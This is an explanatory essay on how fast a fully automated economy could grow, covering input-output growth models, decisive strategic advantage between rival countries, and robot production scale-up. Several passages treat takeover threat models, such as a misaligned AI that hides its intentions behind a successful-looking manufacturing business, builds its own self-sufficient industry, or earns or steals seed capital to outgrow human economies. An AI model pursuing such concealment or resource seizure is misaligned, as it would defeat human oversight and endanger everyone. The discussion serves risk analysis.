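People can also make their reaction time less important by requiring a review before each new step. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A government could similarly require a permit for each new stage of an automated industry, though it would have to do so before the industry was strong enough to ignore the requirement.

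### When a lead becomes decisive

An AI or a country that grows too fast for any regulator to respond may still face rivals that are growing too. Bostrom defines a *decisive strategic advantage* as technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, 2025). The advantage is relative, so an actor can gain it by growing or lose it because others grow.

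Suppose one industry starts at size *A* and grows at a continuous rate *g*₁, while another starts at size *B* and grows at *g*₂. After *t* years, the ratio of their sizes is:

(*A*/*B*) × e^((*g*₁ − *g*₂)*t*)

How fast the ratio between two rivals' sizes changes depends only on the difference between their growth rates. If two countries start out equal and grow at 0.8 and 0.4 a year, the faster one is e^0.8, or 2.2, times as large after two years. The same is true for rates of 0.5 and 0.1. If both grow at the same rate, they stay equal, however high that rate is.

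A country can also get ahead by starting earlier. Binder notes that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. If growth is faster, a shorter lead can give a much larger advantage. A three-month lead means 16% more industry than a rival if industry doubles every 1.2 years, and about 52 times as much if it doubles every 16 days. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, compares this to the Tour de France, where riders get farther apart on a downhill stretch even though the time between them stays the same.

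It is hard to say how large a lead has to be. In the Forethought podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss why twice a rival's economic output could amount to a 30-year technological lead, which would be enough for military dominance. Countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years, so an economy twice the size of its rival is roughly where the rival would be 30 years later.

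This comparison works only if the extra output comes with better technology. Binder's automated industry grows without new inventions, so doubling it would produce twice as many drones of the same design. Numbers would still matter, particularly since an automated arsenal needs few workers to build and few soldiers to use. But a country with nuclear weapons can deter opponents with far larger economies, as North Korea does.

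### Starting from 1% of world industry

An actor with 1% of the world's industry would have to grow 99-fold, or double 6.6 times, to match the other 99%. If the rest of the world doesn't grow, this takes about 150 years at today's doubling time of 23 years, 8 years at a doubling time of 1.2 years, and 3.5 months at a doubling time of 16 days.

Because the rest of the world will also be growing, the time to parity is the natural logarithm of 99, about 4.6, divided by the difference between the two growth rates.

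| Growth of the rest of the world | Leader doubles every 1.2 years | Leader doubles every 16 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 years | 3.5 months |
| 3.1% a year | 8.4 years | 3.5 months |
| Doubles every 4 years | 11 years | 3.5 months |
| Doubles every 2 years | 20 years | 3.6 months |
| Doubles every 1.2 years | never | 3.6 months |
| Doubles every 32 days | never | 7 months |

Ordinary growth elsewhere barely delays a leader whose industry doubles every 1.2 years, but partial automation elsewhere delays it a lot. If the rest of the world's industry doubles every two years, the leader takes 20 years to match it. The leader would by then have about 1,000 times as much industry as the whole world has today, which may be more than the planet can support. Against a leader that doubles every 16 days, the rest of the world gains almost nothing from automating with today's methods, and would need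 the leader's methods or something close to them.

If the others copy those methods, the ratio stops changing once they grow equally fast. Suppose they are two years behind a leader that doubles every 1.2 years. The leader then goes from 1% of world industry to about 3% and stays there. To reach parity, it would have to keep its methods to itself for about eight years, or for only 3.5 months if it doubled every 16 days.

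The others will probably see the expansion. An actor with 1% of the world's industry might use about as much electricity as Britain does, and it would need mines, power stations and factories to match. Satellites can photograph these, and suppliers would notice the orders. But observers can't tell just by seeing a factory who controls it or what its controller wants, so a misaligned AI that hid its intentions could look like a very successful manufacturer.

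Noticing the expansion earlier helps less when growth is very fast. Rivals who notice it at 0.1% of world industry instead of 1% gain the time it takes the leader to double 3.3 times, which is four years in the slower case but only 53 days if the leader doubles every 16 days. If they noticed this faster leader at 1% and took as long to respond as the EU took to open an investigation, they would be about six weeks too late to stop it from reaching parity with them.

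### Could one country outgrow the world?

In the Forethought essay, Davidson leaves war aside and asks whether the country that leads in AI could come to dominate simply by growing. His main argument is that growth in an industrial explosion would keep speeding up as the economy got bigger, so a larger economy would grow faster than a smaller one with the same technology.

The essay illustrates this with an equation in which an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size:

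*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

Here *Y*₀ is the starting output and *k* sets the pace. Suppose one country is twice as large as another and starts out growing at 10% a year, so the smaller one starts at 5%. The larger country is three times the size of the smaller after five years, six times after eight and 11 times after nine. The equation makes the larger country's output infinite after ten years, so it must fail before then, though the lead could become enormous first.

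Trade weakens the argument. If countries trade freely, they grow as a bloc, and the larger bloc grows faster. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the rest of the world could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world this way. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that share, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a comparable rise would give the United States about 70%. (If the ratio of American to foreign output rose eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, the American share would be 73%. The share itself can't rise eightfold from 25%.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

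No country can currently make everything it needs, and advanced chips depend on specialised work in many countries. Davidson imagines that cutting off trade might reduce every country's output to a third of its previous level. A leader with more than half of total output would still be ahead, and at 1.2 years per doubling it would recover in about two years. It could also reduce its dependence on trade gradually, or threaten to stop trading to negotiate better terms.

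Davidson is most convinced by the objection that others would copy the leader. Followers can skip the hard work of invention, as Japan and China did when they grew faster than the United States in the 20th century. Rivals can buy a robot and take it apart. American AI companies would also have strong reasons to spread the technology themselves, because most of the world's workers and factories are abroad. Davidson expects their AI systems to direct workers in German factories, which would then build the first generations of self-copying robots there.

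Preventing this would take a large, coordinated effort, and the companies losing sales would oppose it. Davidson thinks the United States and its allies are most likely to make that effort, as an extension of their restrictions on chip exports to authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power could also do it. He and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian governments might have an advantage in building industry, and so win that race even if they lose the race to AGI.

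One reply on the forum LessWrong, under *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, argues that copying will become much harder once AI systems in a data centre hold all the important knowledge, because there will be no human employees to leak it and no place for a human spy. The commenter concludes that even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow everyone else unless others attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. This is a good point about secrets inside data centres, but it doesn't apply to robots that the leader has sold abroad. Whether copying works also depends on the doubling time. A rival that needs two years to copy a new kind of factory is in time if the leader starts small and doubles every 1.2 years, but much too late if the leader doubles every 16 days.

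The exception for attack and embargo is large, because a country that expects a rival to outgrow it has a reason to act early, while the rival is still weak. An actor that starts with 1% of world industry and doubles every 1.2 years would spend eight years with less industry than its potential opponents. For most of that time, it would need their tolerance, a nuclear deterrent or a good disguise.

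Governments may prefer to join the expansion rather than attack it or stay out. Binder argues that if one American state banned the robots, the factories would move to a neighboring state, and if the United States gave up the robots while China didn't, China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base. Rivals who reason like this will copy the leader, which keeps any one country from getting far ahead but makes the total expansion larger.

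A single company would have a harder time than a country. Davidson's example starts with a company that has a monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of physical capital, against about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. If its capital doubles every month, it has $512 trillion after nine months. Davidson would bet against such rapid growth immediately after AGI, and estimates a doubling time of about a year. At 1.2 years per doubling, the company would need more than ten years, during which it would have to keep its monopoly and fend off the government. At 16 days per doubling, it would need four and a half months. Davidson later added that AI at the end of a software intelligence explosion is a better starting point for the example, and that such capable AI makes rapid doubling more plausible.

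These comparisons assume that each country controls its own industry. If a few companies' AI systems run factories everywhere, as Davidson's German example suggests, a misaligned AI could run both the leader's industry and its rivals'. Copying would then keep the countries level while making them all more dependent on the same AI.

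## How fast an automated industry could copy itself with today's methods

The doubling time of 1.2 years in the comparisons above comes from a calculation of how fast machines could make more machines if they didn't need people to run them. In a 2021 post for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Davidson illustrated the difference with laptops. A billion excellent laptops would help the workers who got them, but the eleventh billion would add little because hardly anyone would need another. If AI systems could use laptops as well as people can, each new laptop could have an AI to use it.

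Once labour is free, growth depends on how fast machines can make more machines. Suppose a workshop's $1 million of machines make $700,000 of new machines a year, while $100,000 of machines wear out. The stock grows at a continuous rate of 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 a year, so it doubles in 0.69/0.6, or about 1.2 years.

The economists Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, write the general case as:

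d*K*/d*t* = *sAK* − *dK*

Here *K* is the stock of machines, *A* is how many machines one machine can build in a year, *s* is the share of output that goes into new machines, and *d* (on the right) is the share of the stock that wears out each year. The growth rate is *sA* − *d*. The workshop has *s* = 1, because it reinvests everything.

### From a workshop to 398 industries

Real machines need steel, electricity and buildings, and making these takes machines too. Suppose that $1 of machines contains 40 cents of steel, that making $1 of machines a year takes 80 cents of machinery in the factory, and that making $1 of steel a year takes $2 of machinery in the steelworks. Making $1 of machines a year then requires 80 cents of machinery in the factory and 80 cents in the steelworks (0.4 × $2), or $1.60 in total. The economy can therefore build new machinery equal to 1/1.6, or 62.5%, of its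 existing stock each year. If 10% of the stock wears out each year, it grows at a continuous rate of 52.5% a year and doubles in 1.3 years.

It reaches that rate only if half of its machinery is in steelworks. With only a quarter there, the factory would run short of steel and make half as many machines.

Governments publish this kind of information for whole economies in *input-output tables*, which show what each industry buys from every other. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) combines the 2017 tables for 398 American industries with official figures on how much equipment and how many buildings each industry has and how fast they wear out. Everything the industries produce has to go somewhere, which gives the material balance:

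*x* = *Ax* + *B*(d*x*/d*t*) + *Dx* + *c* + *e*

In this equation, *x* lists what each industry produces in a year, and *A*, *B* and *D* are tables with a number for every pair of industries. *Ax* is what industries use up in production, such as the steel that goes into cars. *B*(d*x*/d*t*) is new equipment and buildings, which industries need in proportion to how fast their output is rising. *Dx* is replacements for what wears out, *c* is household consumption and *e* is exports.

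To find the fastest possible growth, Binder sets consumption and exports to zero and has every industry grow at the same rate *g*. If *v* is the mix of industries, the balance becomes:

(*I* − *A* − *D*)*v* = *gBv*

*I* stands for total output. The left side is the output that remains after industries have supplied each other and replaced what wore out, and the right side is what they need to expand at rate *g*. The Perron-Frobenius theorem guarantees that only one value of *g* is possible if every industry produces something. That value is the Von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output.

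The size of the economy cancels out of the equation, so a small industry and a large one have the same maximum growth rate. But a small industry can reach that rate on its own only if it includes everything it depends on. A misaligned AI with its own robot factory, for example, would also need mines, steelworks, chip factories and power stations in the right proportions.

In Binder's fastest-growing mix, machinery rises from 1.1% of American output to 17.1%, primary metals from 0.6% to 6.7%, and construction from 4.7% to 19.5%. Shifting today's economy to that mix would take several years, and growth would be slower until then.

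With free labour and factories running as much as they do now, Binder gets a growth rate of 0.61 a year from American data, which means doubling in 1.1 years. The result doesn't seem to be peculiar to the United States. A coarser version with 45 industries, run for 18 rich countries, gives rates from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, with the United States at 0.54. That range excludes Britain and Ireland, whose data produced implausibly high figures.

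### Paying for robots and computers

AI labour still costs money, because it takes robots and computers. Binder assumes that a humanoid robot body costs $30,000, which is below today's prices but plausible if companies make robots the way they make cars. If its work is worth $30 an hour, a robot that works around the clock does about $260,000 of work a year and pays for itself in six weeks.

Computing is cheaper still if 10^15 operations per second are enough to match a human brain. This is Binder's central assumption, an estimate taken from an earlier report by Carlsmith. An eight-chip server costs about $425,000, including its share of the data centre. On this assumption, it can replace about 130 workers, because it runs 24 hours a day. At $70,000 each, those workers cost $9.1 million a year, so the server pays for itself in under three weeks.

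The table shows how Binder's growth rate falls as the assumptions get more realistic. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it. "Emergency" means that plants are staffed around the clock, as in a war economy, with realistic stops for maintenance. In the last column, every plant runs every hour of the week.

| Assumption added | Plants used as now | Existing shifts at full capacity | Emergency | Every hour of the week |
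|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Costlier mining and fuel | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction and delivery lags | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Some output consumed | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

Binder expects a fully automated economy to fall between the last two columns. If everything were reinvested, it would grow at a rate of between 0.59 and 0.95 a year, doubling in nine months to 1.2 years. The upper rate is hard to reach because equipment has to cool and cutting tools have to be changed. It also assumes that machines wear out at the same rate however much they are used. If they wore out in proportion to use, the round-the-clock rate with free labour would be about 0.09 lower.

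Robots and computers slow growth only a little at these prices, but they could slow it a lot if they cost more. If robot bodies and computing both cost ten times as much, the emergency rate falls from 0.79 to 0.46, and the doubling time rises from 11 months to a year and a half. Binder later wrote that a tenfold increase would not affect growth significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a 40% cut. Computing may cost even more than that, because Carlsmith's plausible range for the computing power needed to match the brain spans a factor of 10,000. Replying to comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder accepted that computing costs 1,000 times higher could slow growth a lot, but expected them to fall quickly.

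### Poorer ores and scarcer oil

An economy that keeps doubling has to mine worse and worse deposits. Among the bulk metals, this matters most for copper. In 1900 miners dug ore that was about 2% copper, and today's ore is about 0.5%. Halving the grade means processing twice as much rock to get the same amount of copper. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's buildings and equipment would take roughly as much copper as people have ever mined. Binder estimates that copper mines would then need 1.4 times as much capital per tonne as they do today, and 3.3 times as much in an economy ten times today's size.

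By that point the ore would be close to 0.1% copper. Below that level, copper mostly sits inside the crystals of ordinary rock, and extracting it would take perhaps 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Long before then, aluminium could replace copper in most electrical uses. It conducts 61% as well for the same thickness and weighs a third as much, and the Earth's crust is about 8% aluminium.

Mining is such a small part of the economy that even large cost increases barely slow growth. If mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc needed ten times as much capital, the emergency rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.77. Iron matters more because a fast-growing economy needs a lot of steel, but even the worst iron ores contain about half as much iron as the best.

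Oil is a bigger problem. People have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels, and about 1,500 billion recoverable barrels are left. Binder estimates that doubling the world's capital with today's methods would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, including fuel burned along the way. A fivefold increase would take at least 2,500 billion, more than is left. Coal would last much longer, but burning that much of it would severely damage the climate.

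Binder's main estimate allows for both problems by doubling the capital that mining and fossil fuel extraction need, which lowers the emergency rate from 0.79 to 0.70. The lower rate still looks optimistic for an economy that gives up fossil fuels. When Binder modelled a fully electric economy using projected 2030 costs, the rate was 0.50 with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage. Neither figure includes construction lags. Without better energy technology, a clean automated economy would probably take closer to two years than one to double, as Binder says in the later essay.

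### Waiting for buildings

A factory that takes two years to build uses steel and concrete long before it makes anything. At a 5% cost of capital, the wait adds only about 10% to the cost. But in an economy growing at a continuous rate of 0.8 a year, the same resources could have grown nearly fivefold in that time.

In the workshop example, a six-month delay before each new machine starts work would cut the growth rate from 0.6 to about 0.46. Delays partly limit their own effect, because they slow growth, and a given delay matters less when growth is slower. The effective delay is also only about half the construction time, since builders use materials gradually. For a building that takes a year, the delay ranges from twelve months for the first steel used to almost nothing for the last.

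Binder assumes an average wait of one month for equipment and six months for structures. The figure for structures fits buildings that take about a year to put up, and Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days. Much longer waits would slow growth but not stop it. With waits of six months for equipment and two years for structures, Binder's emergency growth rate (before accounting for costlier mining) falls from 0.79 to 0.46 per year, which still means doubling every year and a half.

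### Saving less than everything

People will want some of the output. If the workshop's owners sell half of the machines it makes, it grows at 0.35 − 0.1 = 0.25 a year and doubles in 2.8 years instead of 1.2. Halving investment cuts growth by more than half because machines wear out at the same rate either way. Binder later gives a figure of 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output, so "half" there seems to mean half of what remains after replacing worn-out equipment.

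To estimate how much people would choose to save, Binder uses a standard formula, which goes back to the economist Frank Ramsey:

*g* = (*r* − *ρ*)/*η*

Here *r* is the Von Neumann growth rate, and *ρ* is how heavily people discount the future, including for the chance that a disaster will deprive them of it. *η* is how quickly extra consumption becomes less valuable to people as they get richer, with estimates ranging from about 1 to 2. Setting *ρ* to 0.1 and *η* to 1.5 reproduces Binder's growth rates of 0.32 a year for emergency use, which would double the economy in 2.2 years, and 0.57 a year for round-the-clock use, which would double it in 1.2 years.

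People would have a strong incentive to save. At a growth rate of 0.59, someone who gave up one car's worth of output today could have about 365 cars' worth in ten years. Competition would also encourage saving, since a country that reinvested only half of its surplus would soon fall far behind a rival that reinvested all of it.

One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked who would be buying a car every other day. Most of the output in this kind of economy is machinery bought by other factories, so growth depends on owners wanting ever more factories rather than on consumers wanting ever more goods. Other readers suggested that arms races, or rulers who want to remake the world, could create that demand. The first reader thought these were special cases and not the natural continuation of today's economy, which is fair as long as people are in charge and mostly want comfortable lives.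 A misaligned AI with its own industry might consume almost nothing, so the growth rates that assume all output is reinvested fit that case better.

### Other routes to a similar number

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note by Davidson and Rose Hadshar, also estimates that robots could initially double in about a year. The first of its two methods compares what factories make with what they cost. In 2022 American manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so they could replace that capital in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think that running factories day and night would more than make up for the cost of labour, and that very capable AI managers could cut the time by another factor of two to four.

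This is a cruder version of Binder's calculation. It overstates growth by leaving out wear and understates it by leaving out what new factories produce during those two years. The larger omission is the capital in the mines and power stations that supply the factories. Input-output tables include that capital.

The second method is to calculate how soon a robot would earn back its cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive does $240,000 of work a year, so if it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. But that price includes only a small share of the cost of an existing factory, and rapid growth requires new factories. If owners normally spread a factory's cost over ten years and robots double every year, each robot's price has to cover about ten times as much of that cost. Building factories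 quickly also costs more. Davidson and Hadshar raise the estimate to one or two years for these reasons, then lower it to a year or less because AI would also replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of a robot's price.

They put less weight on this method, and they say initial doubling times will probably be a few years. They also credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the first method, so its agreement with Binder's figure isn't independent confirmation. Their historical examples are better evidence that such speeds are possible for particular products. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled about every two years while demand was high, though each could draw on a much larger economy for materials and workers.

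Robin Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) reached a similar figure much earlier. In Hanson's model, the economy grows 4.3% a year and doubles every 16 years until computers can replace human workers. It then grows 45% a year and doubles every 18 months. If some jobs are still done only by humans, for example because customers like being served by a person, the doubling time is 27 months.

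The resemblance to Binder's result is partly a coincidence. Most of the growth in Hanson's model comes from the assumption that computer prices halve every two years. If computer prices stay constant, Hanson's formula gives growth of only about 4.3% a year even with machine workers, because it assumes strongly diminishing returns. Doubling all the labour, computers and other capital raises output by only about 70% in Hanson's model, whereas Binder assumes that doubling everything doubles output.

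So much depends on how strongly resources in fixed supply, such as land, slow growth. Trammell and Korinek put the share of natural resources in the economy below 5%. With a 5% share and no new technology, growth would eventually stop, but it would slow very gradually. After a thousandfold expansion, each machine would still produce about 70% as much as at the start. Binder's constant rate is therefore a reasonable approximation for the first several doublings, and the drag Hanson assumes seems too strong for an economy that mostly makes machinery.

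### Why economists forecast slow growth

Most economists expect far slower growth. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. He expects this to add between 1.1% and 1.6% to economic output over the decade, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* An economy growing at a rate of 0.59 a year would add 1.6% in ten days.

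Acemoglu's method multiplies the share of tasks that AI will affect by the average saving on each. For example, if AI affects 5% of the economy's work and makes it 13% cheaper, productivity rises by about 0.65%. The method is sensible for estimating the effect of better office software, but it yields a single gain and leaves out machines that make their own workers and then more machines. The result also depends on what AI can do, and Binder complains that Acemoglu's estimate essentially assumes AI will stay at its 2023 abilities for ten years.

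For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), researchers from the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median respondent in every group forecast annual American economic growth of 2.5%, compared with official and private forecasts of about 2%. Economists' habits of thought can't fully explain the forecast, since the AI experts' median was the same.

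Binder replies that anyone who predicts slow growth is implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen. The survey mostly fits this. Its respondents expected substantial advances in AI by 2030, but these fall well short of robots running every mine and steelworks. The experts also expected substantial economic effects in a "rapid" scenario where AI surpasses people at many mental and physical tasks. But that scenario doesn't cover all tasks, so we still don't know what they think a fully automated economy would do.

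Binder's reply is too strong as a general rule, though. Someone could forecast slow growth up to 2030 because they expect automation to arrive in 2035, or the first factories to take years to build. They could also expect full automation but think that governments will restrict it. Binder expects such restrictions to fail, but that is a political claim that can't be settled with input-output tables.

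### Tasks that machines can't do

The more direct challenge is that physical work may be hard to automate. Marc Bara's *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) starts from the observation that tasks people find easy, such as grasping an object, can be far harder for computers than mathematics. If some essential physical task costs too much to automate, people will keep doing it, and the number of people available will limit growth.

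In Bara's numerical example, computers take over mental work after 11.5 years and physical work only after 92. The 92-year figure is unreliable. The example uses 10^22 operations per year, but Bara puts the world's AI computing capacity at about 10^22 operations per second, which is about 30 million times more. With the per-second figure, computers take over physical work after about six years. But the example also assumes a workforce of only 500,000. With the per-second figure and a billion workers, that takes about 44 years if computing grows 22% a year, as Bara assumes, or 13 years if it doubles every year.

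Even a few tasks that machines can't do could limit growth if every product needs them. Suppose machines can do 19 tasks out of 20 and people have to do the last one. Binder points out that the people who used to do the other 19 could move to the remaining task, so production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers. At 1.2 years per doubling, that would take about five years. If people still had to do one task in five, production could grow only fivefold, which would take less than three years. Binder expects AI to have automated the last tasks by then. The calculation assumes that displaced workers can do the remaining work, but a former accountant might not be able to align the mirrors in a chip-making machine.

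How much a hard-to-automate task slows growth depends on where it is in the economy. Trammell and Korinek show that machines could multiply rapidly even if the things people consume still needed human labour. If nobody can automate babysitting, babysitting will become expensive, but machines will still be able to build more steelworks. A task that resists automation inside a mine or a machine-tool factory would be a much more serious obstacle to growth.

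The evidence from robotics mildly supports Binder. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and have since used similar machines to build underwater structures and perform surgery. The hardware was good enough for skilled work when a person controlled it. But these machines were expensive and did specialised jobs, so they don't show that a $30,000 robot could do everything a maintenance crew does.

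### What the calculation leaves out

Binder's economy uses the production methods of 2017, which engineers designed around human workers. Factories without people could do without lighting, walkways and eight-hour shifts, and companies usually learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them. Both would raise the growth rate. Binder also treats normal depreciation as wear, although companies scrap much of their equipment because something better is available. In an economy with no new technology, that equipment would last longer.

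Other omissions probably make the rate too high. In the model, doubling an industry's equipment and other inputs always doubles its output. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* doubted this for advanced computer chips. Their supply chain is very complex and has long lead times, so the reader thought that doubling production every year with today's technology could be difficult. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital that a fast-growing economy needs, so the economy can compensate for slow suppliers by building more of them. The reader answered that the bottleneck might appear at the fourth doubling instead of the first. Binder acknowledged that the problem might not show up in such a broad industry category and that a more detailed analysis was still to come.

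In an input-output table, a dollar spent on an ordinary chipmaking tool looks much the same as a dollar spent on one of the lithography machines that print the most advanced circuits. Money can't always buy more of those machines quickly, so it seems reasonable to worry that the table hides a bottleneck. But an automated economy could use older, simpler chips in much of its machinery, and it might keep growing with fewer advanced ones.

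The calculation also leaves out whether anyone will develop AI that can do all the work, whether its owners will build the factories, and whether governments will allow it. Vasco Grilo reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Fin Moorhouse's interview with Binder, on the Effective Altruism Forum and commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but says "very little about its likelihood". He is right, and Binder's figures are mostly conditional anyway. Someone who thinks full automation has a 40% chance of arriving by 2045, and a 50% chance of leading to all-out industrial growth if it does, should put the chance of an explosion at 20%. The input-output tables help in estimating the 50%, because they make it hard to argue that factories couldn't grow that fast, but they are almost no help in estimating the 40%.

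## The first years: robots, factories and the shift to heavy industry

Even if AI could do every job tomorrow, the economy would take several years to start doubling annually. Binder's steady growth rates apply to an economy made up largely of machine shops, steelworks and building sites, whereas today's American economy mostly produces consumer goods and services. It would first have to build up the industries that make factories.

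### Starting from a small seed

In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, Binder first estimates the delay with a simple model. Investors set up a sector staffed entirely by robots, alongside an ordinary economy that produces *Y* a year and goes on doing so. A share *s* of *Y* goes to the new sector, which reinvests everything it makes and would grow at a rate *g* by itself. The new sector's capital, *K*, therefore grows by:

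d*K*/d*t* = *gK* + *sY*

If it starts from nothing, its capital after *t* years is:

*K* = (*sY*/*g*) × (e^(*gt*) − 1)

Suppose each unit of yearly output needs *k* units of capital. Total output has doubled once the new sector produces as much as the ordinary economy, which happens when *K* = *kY*. Solving for the time gives:

*T* = (1/*g*) × ln(1 + *gk*/*s*)

In the United States, *k* is about 3. The table shows how many years total output takes to double.

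| Share of output diverted | *g* = 0.3 | *g* = 0.6 | *g* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 6.9 | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| 1% | 15 | 8.7 | 6.2 |
| 0.1% | 23 | 12.5 | 8.8 |

At *g* = 0.6, cutting the seed from 13% to 0.1% adds only eight years, because after the first 14 months the new sector adds more capital from its own output than it receives from outside, however small the seed.

Binder treats 13% of output as an upper limit, since that is roughly what American businesses and households invest in buildings and equipment. That seems generous, because the ordinary economy needs much of this investment to replace what wears out. If the economy could spare only 4% of output, the first doubling would take 6.4 years.

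The seed also matters for a misaligned AI acting alone. An AI that could earn or steal 0.1% of American output, about $30 billion a year, would need more than twelve years to match the American economy at *g* = 0.6. It could do so much faster if investors and governments built the new industry for it.

### Heavy industry first

The simple model assumes that the ordinary economy can supply whatever the new sector needs. In a second model, Binder drops this assumption and follows 71 American industries separately. A planner decides what each industry should build, while household consumption and net exports stay at their present levels.

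According to the turnpike theorem, anyone planning far enough ahead should first move the economy to its fastest-growing mix of industries, and switch to making what they ultimately want only near the end of the plan. A government that wanted houses and a misaligned AI that wanted data centres would therefore build much the same things at first, so early construction would reveal little about an AI's goals.

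In this model, output of machinery and metals doubles within months because the economy makes so little of them now. Electricity and other utilities grow the slowest of the important sectors, because they are already large and new power stations take a lot of capital. Binder treats energy output as the best single measure of the economy's size, because everything else needs energy. The table shows how long energy output takes to double if plants run around the clock.

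| Saving and construction lag | First doubling | Second doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Everything above present consumption saved, no lag | 2.4 years | 1.4 years |
| 50% of output saved, half-year lag | 4.3 years | 2.3 years |
| 30% saved, half-year lag | 5.3 years | 3.2 years |
| 50% saved, one-year lag | 5.8 years | 2.6 years |
| 30% saved, one-year lag | 6.7 years | over 3.3 years |

Binder considers four to five years most plausible for the first doubling. The second doubling takes about half as long because most of the shift to heavy industry is over by then.

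That range assumes that plants run for many more hours than they do now. With today's working hours, the first doubling takes 4.3 years even if new plants open instantly. The average lag of 0.3 to 0.5 years is Binder's estimate for experienced robot builders, and the first wave of construction would probably be slower. On the other hand, the economy may already have partly shifted towards automation and machine-making by the time AGI arrives. For a country that builds as slowly as the United States, five to seven years looks more realistic than four.

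The shift to heavy industry is hard to accelerate. The United States has about $50 trillion of buildings and equipment, but converting what it doesn't need for growth speeds things up by at most a few months, even if nothing is lost in the process. Much of this capital is housing, which is little use for making machine tools, and most of the rest supplies things that people still want. Saving more than about 70% of output doesn't help, because the machine-making industries can't expand fast enough to use the money.

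People would notice the change early. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, so the prices of physical goods would rise at first. More people might work in factories during the boom.

### From thousands of robots to millions

Binder's economy has about 20 million robots by the fourth year and hundreds of millions by the eighth. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that the world made only about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Production had been doubling every six months, but most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. Four-legged robots are a better guide because companies buy them for inspection and security. Manufacturers made about 81,000 of them in 2025, and output was doubling every ten months.

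Humanoid robot production has kept rising quickly, though counts differ by a factor of two. An ninh Thủ đô's *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng* reports that the research firm Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100 shipments worldwide in the first half of 2026, more than three times as many as a year earlier. *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026) gives a slightly higher figure. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports that a Chinese industry group counted more than 40,000 from China alone but did not disclose its method. Few of these robots do economically useful work yet.

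Growth rates from such small numbers can be misleading. The Chinese company PrimeBOT went from its 5,000th personal robot to its 10,000th in 14 days, according to Global Times' *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*. If its total kept doubling every fortnight, there would be more PrimeBOT robots than people within nine months. But 5,000 robots a fortnight is just 130,000 a year, a respectable output for one factory.

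Demand would change completely if robots could do most manual work. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd assumes that a humanoid costs $100,000 and gets 20% cheaper each time production doubles. After ten doublings it would cost about $10,000, or 40 cents an hour over three years of continuous work. Maintenance, electricity and computing cost extra, but Todd expects the total to fall below $1 an hour eventually. A reader objected that a car driven 20 hours a day for three years would cover about a million miles and wear out two engines. Todd accepted that the hardware might cost twice as much, but a robot would still be far cheaper than a worker in a rich country.

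Denain and Rivière imagine that this surge in demand comes at the end of 2027. They assume that ordinary engineers, managers and factory workers run the expansion, and that robots don't help build more robots. Wars are the closest precedents for such sudden demand.

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold | 8 months |
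| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold | 13 months |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | none | 4.65-fold | 5 months |
| Small drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold | 30 months |
| American and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | none | 1.7-fold | 16 months |

Apart from the rubber and the drones, demand multiplied the yearly growth factor by roughly 1.4 to 2.2. A similar boost would let established kinds of robots double every 10 to 16 months, and four-legged ones every five to eight. Robot production could grow faster than in these precedents, because robots that replace manual workers would be worth far more than tanks. It could also grow more slowly, because wartime governments had the power to order car companies to stop making cars. Even with that power and plenty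 of money, the United States took four years to build its synthetic rubber industry.

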